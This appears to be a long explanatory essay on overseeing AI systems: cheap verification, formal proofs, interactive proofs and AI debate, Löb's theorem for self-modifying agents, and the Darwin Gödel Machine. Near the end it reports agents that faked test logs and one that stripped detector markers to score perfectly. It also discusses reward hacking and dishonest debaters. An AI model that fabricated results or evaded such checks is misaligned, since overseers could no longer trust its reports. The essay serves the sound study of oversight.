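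Harms that people do not recognize until later are harder still. Conant and Ashby distinguish a regulator that responds to the causes of a disturbance from one that responds only to errors. A cow regulates its temperature in both ways. If its blood cools, its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. Normally, though, nerves in its skin detect cold air and start the heating before the blood cools. Regulation by error alone can never be perfect, because something has to go wrong before the regulator receives any information. This is acceptable when the errors are small and reversible, but an overseer who learns about a disaster only from its effects cannot prevent it.

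An overseer that knows only part of what the work is supposed to achieve can be nearly as useful as one that knows all of it, and much more useful than one that knows none. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested this on a language model that judged other AI output in a feedback loop, varying how many of an instruction's requirements the judge saw. The loop's result was −0.120 when the judge saw none of them, +0.042 when it saw 63 percent, and +0.048 when it saw them all.

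More bandwidth would not help an overseer who examines a harmful action and sees nothing wrong with it. She will approve it, however many responses she has and however quickly she can make them. She needs some way to check work that she could not have predicted or done herself.

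## Checking the work of a system one cannot predict

Overseers often need only to check a system's work, which can be far easier than predicting it. Some writers argue that people can never predict a system more intelligent than they are. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes a passage in which the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge expected extrapolation to break down once such systems exist. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea into a principle, which is largely right.

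### A chess player whose moves nobody can foresee

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates the argument with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone who always knew Deep Blue's next move could play at least as well by making that move. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot always know its next move, at least without a machine's help.

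*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents an argument as a proof that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

The proof applies only to a predictor who gets every decision right, without help and in time. A commenter on Arbital's page noted that a person could find Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper, but far too late. A second computer running the same program could find them in time, if the program doesn't use randomness. Even a beginner can predict a player's move when only one is legal. *On Controllability of AI* accepts that forecasts of a superintelligence could still be better than random.

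People can also predict the result of a chess game without predicting the moves. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 percent of the time, counting a draw as half a win, and one rated 800 points above is expected to score 99 percent. As the gap grows, a weaker observer becomes surer of the result even though the moves get harder to predict. But this works only because the observer knows that the stronger player is trying to win. An overseer who doesn't know an AI's goals can expect the AI to achieve them but can't predict the result.

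An AI can also make its actions predictable by submitting a plan and then following it exactly. Anyone who has read the plan can predict every step, but the overseer still has to judge whether the plan is good.

### When checking is cheaper than doing

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, describes a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But a computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs.

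NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. As of early December 2026, nobody had proved that the two classes differ, so a fast way to find the 300 friends might still exist.

Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is a case where the saving is easy to calculate. Each entry in the product of two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, A and B, is a sum of 1,000 products. With a million entries, the usual method takes a billion multiplications. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper way to check whether a matrix C is the product:

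1. Toss a coin 1,000 times to get a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and compare the two final columns.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million multiplications, so the check takes three million. The columns always match if C is correct, and they differ at least half the time if it is wrong.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose an AI submits 51 in place of 50. There are four possible choices of r.

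| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Does the check find the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

The error is in the second column of C, so the check finds it whenever the second entry of r is 1. In general, if column j of C contains an error, changing entry j of r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so at most one of the two values of that entry can hide the error. After 20 independent rounds, the chance of missing it is at most 1 in 2^20, which is less than one in a million. All 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, or 6 percent of the original billion.

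This guarantee holds even if the AI chose its error to escape detection, as long as it must submit C before anyone chooses r. An AI that knew r would be (1, 0) could put an error in the second column of C without being caught.

There is now a proof that checking a matrix product takes less arithmetic than computing it, at least for very large matrices. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that multiplying two n by n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. One round of Freivalds' check takes about 3n², which is less than this minimum once n exceeds 1,296. Twenty rounds provably take less than the minimum only when n exceeds about 207 million. In practice, checking saves work for much smaller matrices, because ordinary software uses far more than the minimum. The proof covers methods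 that only add, subtract, multiply and divide, and nobody has proved a similar limit for computers that can manipulate individual bits.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A mathematical proof can be very hard to find, but a program can check it quickly if it is in a suitable language. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how, on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant stays easy to compute as matrices grow, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

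Both proofs end with a diagonal argument, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because methods limited to adding and multiplying may be much weaker than ordinary computation.

Both companies also published the proofs in Lean, a formal language with a proof checker like the one used for seL4, so nobody needs to trust the AI or understand how it found the proof. Aaronson considers this a much higher standard of certainty than journals normally require.

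People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about someone mistranslating a theorem, so that Lean verifies a different one. For example, VP ≠ VNP is about calculations that can reuse intermediate results. If the Lean definition left out this reuse, the theorem would be weaker, but Lean would still accept its proof. To catch such a mistake, a mathematician has to read the final statement and its definitions, but not the whole proof.

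A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives the wrong value at x = 0. ChatGPT was supposed to translate this argument into Lean, but it produced a correct proof using (x − 1)²(x + 1) instead. The researchers also found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, so the mismatches matter mainly to people who want to rely on the written argument.

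Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem. A mathematician can still compare a particular theorem with its Lean version.

### Questioning a more powerful machine

Some true claims have no short proof that anyone knows of. A list of names can show that 300 people on Facebook are all friends with one another, but no similar list can show that no such group exists. An interactive proof can help in such cases. A verifier with limited time asks random questions of a prover with unlimited computing power, so that the prover can't prepare false answers.

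In 1990, Adi Shamir built on work by Fortnow and others to prove that a verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory (IP = PSPACE). The problem must have an exact definition, the verifier needs random numbers that the prover can't predict, and a tiny chance of error remains.

A small example shows the main technique. Suppose a prover claims that the four values of g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 1, with x and y each equal to 0 or 1, add up to 10. The true total is 9. The verifier can expose the error by computing only one value of g:

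1. The verifier asks for a formula in x for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The true formula is 5x + 2, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. To defend the total of 10, the prover has to send a false formula, such as 6x + 2.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 7. The false formula gives 44, so the prover now has to defend the claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 44. The true sum is 37.
3. The verifier asks for a formula in y for g(7, y). The prover needs one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 44, such as 14y + 15. The true formula is 7y + 15.
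4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3. The false formula gives 57, but g(7, 3) is 36, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The false claim goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick a point where a false formula agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so this is very unlikely if the verifier chooses from a large set of numbers. With 30 variables, the sum has over a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 rounds and one value of g.

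### Two systems that argue

Many questions about an AI's work don't have an exact formula, so Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people could judge a debate between two AI systems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and another, the critic, looks for mistakes. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that uses a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, and a person can check that without reading the rest of the code.

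Irving and colleagues proved that, with ideal debaters, a judge with polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge answers the final small question correctly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with s logic gates can answer a question, the judge needs to read at most log s + 3 bits of the debate, which is 33 bits for a billion gates.

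Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. A quick test shows the opponent that the number isn't prime, but the opponent has to find a factor to identify which claim is false, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Both debaters know the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also came up in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

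One solution, doubly-efficient debate, requires a debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent then only has to point to a wrong step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains that both debaters can work in polynomial time and that the number of questions for the judge grows more slowly than the length of the input. The guarantee holds only if such an argument exists and, when the judge's answers are partly random, if small changes in their probabilities don't affect the conclusion too much.

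Prover-estimator debate avoids writing everything out. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into parts, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. If she is right about the direction of his error, she earns points in proportion to its size. In the last round, a person judges the remaining small claim.

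Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1 and she gains little. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 0.01. Alice also earns points at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate for the whole question. For the 600-digit number, Bob can use the quick test, so her false claim earns almost no points.

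The theorem behind this method makes several assumptions:

- Whether the right answer is yes or no, a proof of it exists that is not too long, and people can judge its smallest steps correctly.
- An honest Alice can answer every part of her argument for nearly all questions.
- Her argument is stable, which means that small chances of error in the parts cause only a small chance of error in the conclusion.
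- Bob has more computing power than Alice, and his advantage over a dishonest Alice holds on average, not for every question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each part of an argument has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. An argument with 1,000 essential steps has a ρ of 1,000. The method may reject such an argument even if it is correct, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing by using one.

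The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but the theorem allows it to be much greater. The limit on his effort contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. With ten parts, this factor is about a billion. The limit also grows quickly with the number of levels in the debate. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, an honest Alice can count on averaging only 1/4,096 of a point. The precision Bob needs to tell her apart from a dishonest Alice multiplies his effort by more than 16 million. These are upper limits, and real debaters may need far less effort.

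An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error for the July 2026 version.

### Experiments with debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate helped people somewhat. It covers five experiments with 507 people in total, on little-known scientific and technological topics. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three short turns each. The judges chose the statement they believed before and after reading the debate.

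| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate improved human judges' accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but individual judges were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on that statement rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the benefit extends to related statements.

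Debate seems to help AI judges only under certain conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested it on programming and logic tasks. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement instead of debating. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by an average of 6.3 percent but made those of two stronger judges 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse.

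Debate may be more useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Carro et al., 2026) presents what it describes as the first evidence that training with debate leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on feedback from another AI. Reward hacking is when a model learns to get high scores without doing the task properly. Other researchers have found that debaters in training can also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

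These experiments do not test the theorems directly. The theorems reduce a dispute to one small question that the judge can answer reliably, but the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment had to weigh six speeches on an unfamiliar subject.

### The cost of agreeing on what is right

A check needs a standard, and people and AI systems may first have to agree on one. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proved in 2025 that this has a minimum cost. In his model, N people and AI systems exchange messages until their estimates for each of M objectives differ by at most ε, with high probability. For some objectives and starting beliefs, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

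M N² log(1/ε)

The minimum for 1,000 objectives is therefore 1,000 times the minimum for one, however rational the participants are. Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values will inevitably lead to misalignment, and recommends agreeing on a smaller set of objectives. The recommendation is sensible, but the formula alone shows only that the minimum rises with the number of objectives, not that failure is inevitable. Whether people can meet that minimum depends on how many objectives and how much time they have.

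Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that a filter with much less computing power than the model it screens cannot catch every harmful request, because an attacker can disguise a request so that only the model can decode it.

### Which work people can check cheaply

Work is easiest to check when the standard is exact and the work itself contains the evidence. If an AI proposes a delivery route shorter than 500 kilometers, anyone can add up the distances. If it claims that no shorter route exists, checking is harder, although an interactive proof could in principle verify the claim. The difficulty of checking software often falls between these two cases. Developers can sometimes prove that software meets a precise specification, as they did with the seL4 kernel, but otherwise customers have to rely on tests.

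Some work can be judged exactly, but not quickly. A forecast of a child's school grades in six years will be easy to score, but only after six years. Whether a new drug is safe depends on its effects in patients, so even a strong argument that it is safe cannot replace a trial.

Other work has no exact standard to check it against. A city that asks an AI how to reform its taxes can check the arithmetic in the answer, but not whether the plan is fair. Debate might help by drawing attention to weak points, but the experiments so far give little reason to rely on it for important decisions.

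Even a perfect check covers only the submitted work. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the AI stayed within its permissions while looking for it. An overseer can reduce this risk by running the AI on an isolated computer and accepting nothing from it except the proof.

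## Löb's theorem and a system that trusts its successor

An AI that builds its own successor could follow the same rule as an overseer who accepts only a checked proof, replacing itself with a new version only after proving that the new version is safe. Each new version would do the same, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that an AI with this rule has trouble approving even a successor that reasons exactly as it does. The trouble comes from two theorems about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

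### What a system cannot prove about itself

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules exact enough for a program to check any proof in it. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. Because checking a proof is a calculation, Peano arithmetic can express a statement like "P has a proof" as a statement about numbers.

A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that no consistent system can prove its own consistency if it includes Peano arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Mathematicians can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but they need a stronger system.

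The logician Martin Löb published a more general result in 1955. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. A consistent system therefore can't prove that sentence for every P, even though the sentence amounts to "my proofs are right".

The proof uses three facts about provability, which the course text *The Unprovability of Consistency* lists:

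- If the system proves A, it also proves that A is provable.
- The system proves that if A and "A implies B" are both provable, so is B.
- The system proves that if A is provable, then "A is provable" is provable too.

Suppose the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true". A method like the one that gives a program access to its own text produces a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". The system can then reason as follows:

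1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable, because it is equivalent to L.
2. "L is provable" is also provable, by the third fact.
3. By the second fact, P is therefore provable, so P is true by the starting assumption.
4. These steps prove "if L is provable, then P". But that is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L.
5. By the first fact, the system also proves that L is provable. Together with step 4, this proves P.

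Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is "0 = 1". A system that proved its own consistency would prove that 0 = 1 is not provable. It would then prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. By Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

### A pharmacy that wants better software

Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* describes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent, which takes an action only if it has found a proof, in some system S, that the action achieves its goal. Suppose such an agent runs a hospital pharmacy and approves a prescription only if it can prove in S that the dose is safe. It considers replacing itself with a faster version that follows the same rule and also uses S.

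The old version can't predict every dose the new one will approve. If it could, there would be little point in the replacement. But it can read the new version's code and prove that the new version will approve a dose only after finding a proof in S that the dose is safe. To conclude that an approved dose is safe, the old version also needs the principle that if S proves a dose is safe, then the dose is safe.

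If S proved this principle for every dose, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every dose is safe, including lethal ones. So if S is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, it cannot prove the principle, and the old version cannot approve the new one in this way. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

The problem remains when computing power is limited. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources for writing and checking proofs.

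An agent can still trust a system weaker than its own. Let T(0) be Peano arithmetic, and let T(n) be T(n−1) plus axioms stating that everything T(n−1) proves is true. An agent that starts with T(3) can approve a short line of successors.

| Version | System it uses | Strongest successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T(3) | T(2) |
| 2 | T(2) | T(1) |
| 3 | T(1) | T(0) |
| 4 | T(0) | only systems weaker than T(0) |

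Each replacement uses up one level, so every version has weaker mathematics than the one it replaces, even though the aim was improvement. In practice the loss may not matter much. Designers who believe Peano arithmetic could start at T(1,000,000), which allows a million replacements, and few questions about doses need anything beyond T(0).

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive strength. But endless trust can create another problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button, but it doesn't matter when. On the first day it proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press the button itself. If every later agent reasons the same way, the button never gets pressed. The forum post *Vingean Reflection* notes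 that existing solutions handle both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle, but calls them "by no means satisfactory".

### Keeping the old checker

A simpler solution for the pharmacy is that the new version could look for proofs and send each one to the old version's checker, which would approve the dose only if the proof is correct. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests similar limits, such as letting the second agent think but not act, or letting the machine rewrite only some parts of its code. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that every change a program makes to itself should carry a proof, so that properties of the whole system can be proved even as it keeps changing.

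People can vouch for an unlimited number of generations in this way. Suppose that every version of the pharmacy software must send its proofs to the same T(0) checker, and that no version can alter or bypass it. Anyone who accepts T(1) can then prove that no version will approve a dangerous dose, because each approved dose has a proof of safety in T(0), and T(1) includes the principle that whatever T(0) proves is true. The hospital doesn't need the software to prove this about itself, which the software can't do in T(0).

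Löb's theorem therefore prevents a system from justifying its own reasoning, but it does not prevent outsiders from doing so. A fixed checker also ends the regress of supervisors who each need a supervisor, as it did for the seL4 kernel. However, every version must express its decisions as proofs in the same old system. A successor that recognizes dangerous prescriptions by statistical patterns might be far better than its predecessors but unable to provide the proof the checker requires for any dose.

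### The five-dollar bill

An agent that compares its options by proof can also mislead itself, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show in *Embedded Agency*. In their example, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If P is provable, an agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, and the second half is also true because the agent doesn't take the $10, which makes its condition false. The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it also proves P, and the agent takes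 the $5.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents avoid this trap because they only need a proof about the action they take. Fallenstein points out that the trap returns for an agent that chooses a fallback option unless it can prove another option is better. This is a natural rule for self-improvement, where the fallback is the current version. Such an agent might prove that keeping its current version would be a disaster, and replace it with a worse one. The proof would be correct, but only because the agent never keeps its current version.

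Demski and Garrabrant say that uncertainty about the hardware often doesn't help. An agent that occasionally acts at random can learn from experience what its other options lead to, but what it learns may be wrong. For example, a security guard who steals once at random might get away with it, but no one would hire a guard known to steal as a policy.

### Trust that falls short of proof

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, supported much of this work. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on what they call Vingean reflection, an agent's reliable reasoning about far more intelligent future versions of itself. Vinge's principle implies that the agent can't predict in detail what those versions will do, so it has to reason about them abstractly. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely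 to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs, but they studied agents that do because they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

One alternative is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents whose knowledge is true and whose beliefs rest on strong evidence, but who don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem does not follow in this logic. However, the three facts used in Löb's proof are theorems about ordinary proofs in arithmetic, so an agent can avoid Löb's theorem only if its beliefs rest on something other than such proofs.

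Probabilities are the most natural substitute. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities if it has access to them only to within some error, which can be as small as one likes. A sentence such as "my probability for this sentence is less than one half" then causes no contradiction, because the system gives it a probability of one half and can't determine which side of one half the exact value is on. A reflective oracle avoids contradictions in a similar way, and this system has a similar drawback, which is that no practical computer could run it.

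*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that a computer can run, at least in principle. It assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises these probabilities as it computes. Each probability is treated as a price. If a statement has a probability of 30 percent, anyone may buy or sell, for 30 cents, a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

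A logical inductor eventually learns every pattern that a trader could otherwise exploit for profit. For example, if its axioms are consistent, it becomes confident that they will not produce a contradiction within a million steps, or within any other number of steps that someone can compute in advance. This confidence is compatible with Gödel's theorem, which rules out a proof of consistency from those same axioms.

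A logical inductor also learns to trust its own later beliefs. For a statement φ and a probability p, the theorem is roughly

E[1(φ) · I(later probability of φ > p)] ≳ p · E[I(later probability of φ > p)]

Here E is the reasoner's current expectation, and 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if false. I is 0 if the later probability is not above p, rises gradually as the probability passes p, and is 1 once it is clearly above p. The symbol ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time".

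For example, suppose φ is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Before calculating the digit, the reasoner should give φ a probability of about 10 percent. If it then learns that its later self will be more than 90 percent sure of φ, it should immediately become at least about 90 percent sure. *Logical Induction* (2016) also proves that the reasoner's present probability is about equal to the average probability it expects to hold later.

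The change in I must be gradual. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be less than p". If the present self learned that the later probability was above p, it would know that φ was false and would be right to disagree with its later self. The theorem avoids this by giving the present self only approximate knowledge of the later probability.

This result is the closest thing so far to a theorem of justified self-trust, but it provides little practical assurance. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, doesn't make decisions, and may take an extremely long time to reach the promised accuracy. The later self in the theorem is also the same algorithm after running for longer. A redesigned successor could have different goals, so trusting its beliefs would not be a reason to trust its actions.

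Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them. Their agents maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes, and make each choice by asking what they would have committed to beforehand. Demski and colleagues sketch a proof that, on certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The agent needs to know which rule it will use to choose later, but not what it will choose.

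The assumptions are demanding. Each modification may change only one later choice and may not cause further modifications, which excludes most of what people mean by self-improvement. The agent's choices must not require coordination with each other. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best one. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of Vinge's principle. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, shows that if this estimate is too low by at most ε, no modification looks better than the best alternative by more than ε. The agent's motive to modify itself would disappear only if learning reduced ε to zero for all modifications at once.

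A tiling theorem also guarantees only that an agent keeps its properties. If its goals are bad, it will keep those too.

### Proving an improvement and testing one

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code. While it works on its task, part of it searches for a proof that a rewrite would increase its expected utility. When it finds one, it makes the change. The proof must also show that making the change now is better than continuing to search for other rewrites.

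The machine can approve a faster sorting routine by proving that the routine gives the same results in less time. Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle when the value of a rewrite depends on later proofs being right, for example when the rewrite replaces the part that searches for proofs. Even without Löb's theorem, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out, an agent that proves things about its environment has to start from assumed probabilities, and its proofs are no more reliable than those assumptions. If the agent's model of the market is wrong, for example, a new trading program may lose money despite a valid proof that it will make money.

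Nobody built a practical Gödel machine. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), programs that rewrite themselves became feasible only with language models, and the best-known design replaced the proof with a test. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduces this design, which keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it picks agents from the archive and has them modify their own code. It tests the modified agents on programming tasks, adds those that still work to the archive and discards the rest. An agent with a mediocre score can stay in the archive and later have excellent descendants.

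The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Much of the improvement came from better tools for editing files and from trying several solutions before choosing one. The language model inside the agents stayed the same.

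The tests also rewarded cheating. Some agents wrote fake logs of tests they had not run. The researchers then had the machine work on this problem, and scored the agents with a detector that relied on special markers in the logs. One agent kept fabricating results but got a perfect score by removing the markers. People noticed only because they read the agent's code and logs.

The machine couldn't rewrite the process that chose which agents to modify and which to keep. That process was a fixed point of control, like the pharmacy's old checker, but it relied on test scores. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two later systems that relax such limits, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent by how well its descendants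 do as well as by its own score. This is closer to the criterion for Schmidhuber's machine, which was whether a change would be beneficial in the long run, but it gives only an estimate.

Large AI companies also use AI to build better AI. This doesn't require a proof that the next model will be safe, and nobody knows how to write one for a large language model. In September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it speeds up its own research this way (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the acceleration was creating new dangers. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

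The risk of relying on tests grows with the number of generations. Suppose that each time an AI replaces itself, there is an independent 1 percent chance that an unsafe version passes the tests. The chance that 100 replacements are all safe is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Raising that to 99 percent would require tests that let through an unsafe version only about once in 10,000 replacements. The risk could be higher than this calculation suggests, since if an AI learned to pass one test deceptively, its successors would probably inherit that skill. With correct proofs of the right property, the risk does not grow with each replacement, which is the best reason for wanting them despite their difficulty.

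### Can a program write one more complex than itself?

Some people argue that self-improvement must stall because no program can write a program more complex than itself. Algorithmic information theory, which measures how far data can be compressed, contains a true statement that sounds like this. The complexity K(x) of a text x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. If a program p takes no input and outputs another program q, then

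K(q) ≤ length of p + c

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The reason is simple: p is itself a program that outputs q, so the shortest such program can't be much longer. The same applies to a whole line of successors that take no input. To specify the program in generation n, it is enough to give the first program and the number n. After a million generations, the limit has risen by only about 20 bits plus a small overhead.

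But K measures how hard a program is to describe, not what it can do. A record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits but can't do anything. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and went from random moves to beating the strongest chess programs. Yet anyone with the short training program and a record of the random choices it made could in principle reproduce all the millions of numbers in the finished networks, so by this measure the networks were hardly more complex than the program and that record. K also ignores running time, so a successor that does the same work a thousand times faster might count as no more complex.

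The limit applies only to programs that take in no outside data. A program that reads data can write a successor more complex than itself by up to about the length of the data. Language models learn from trillions of words, and the Darwin Gödel Machine learned from the results of its tests.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved a related theorem that does impose a limit, though only on proofs. For any sound formal system that can express these ideas, there is a number L such that the system can't prove that any particular text has a complexity greater than L. If it could do so for arbitrarily large numbers, a short program could search all proofs for the first one showing that some text has a complexity greater than a billion, and output that text. The program would only have to contain the system's axioms and the number one billion, so it would be far shorter than a billion bits. The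 text's complexity would then be less than a billion, which contradicts the proof.

But such texts are easy to produce. If someone tosses a coin L + 20 times and writes down the results, the chance that the resulting text has complexity L or less is under 1 in 500,000. The system can't prove that any particular one of these texts has complexity above L, even though almost all of them do.

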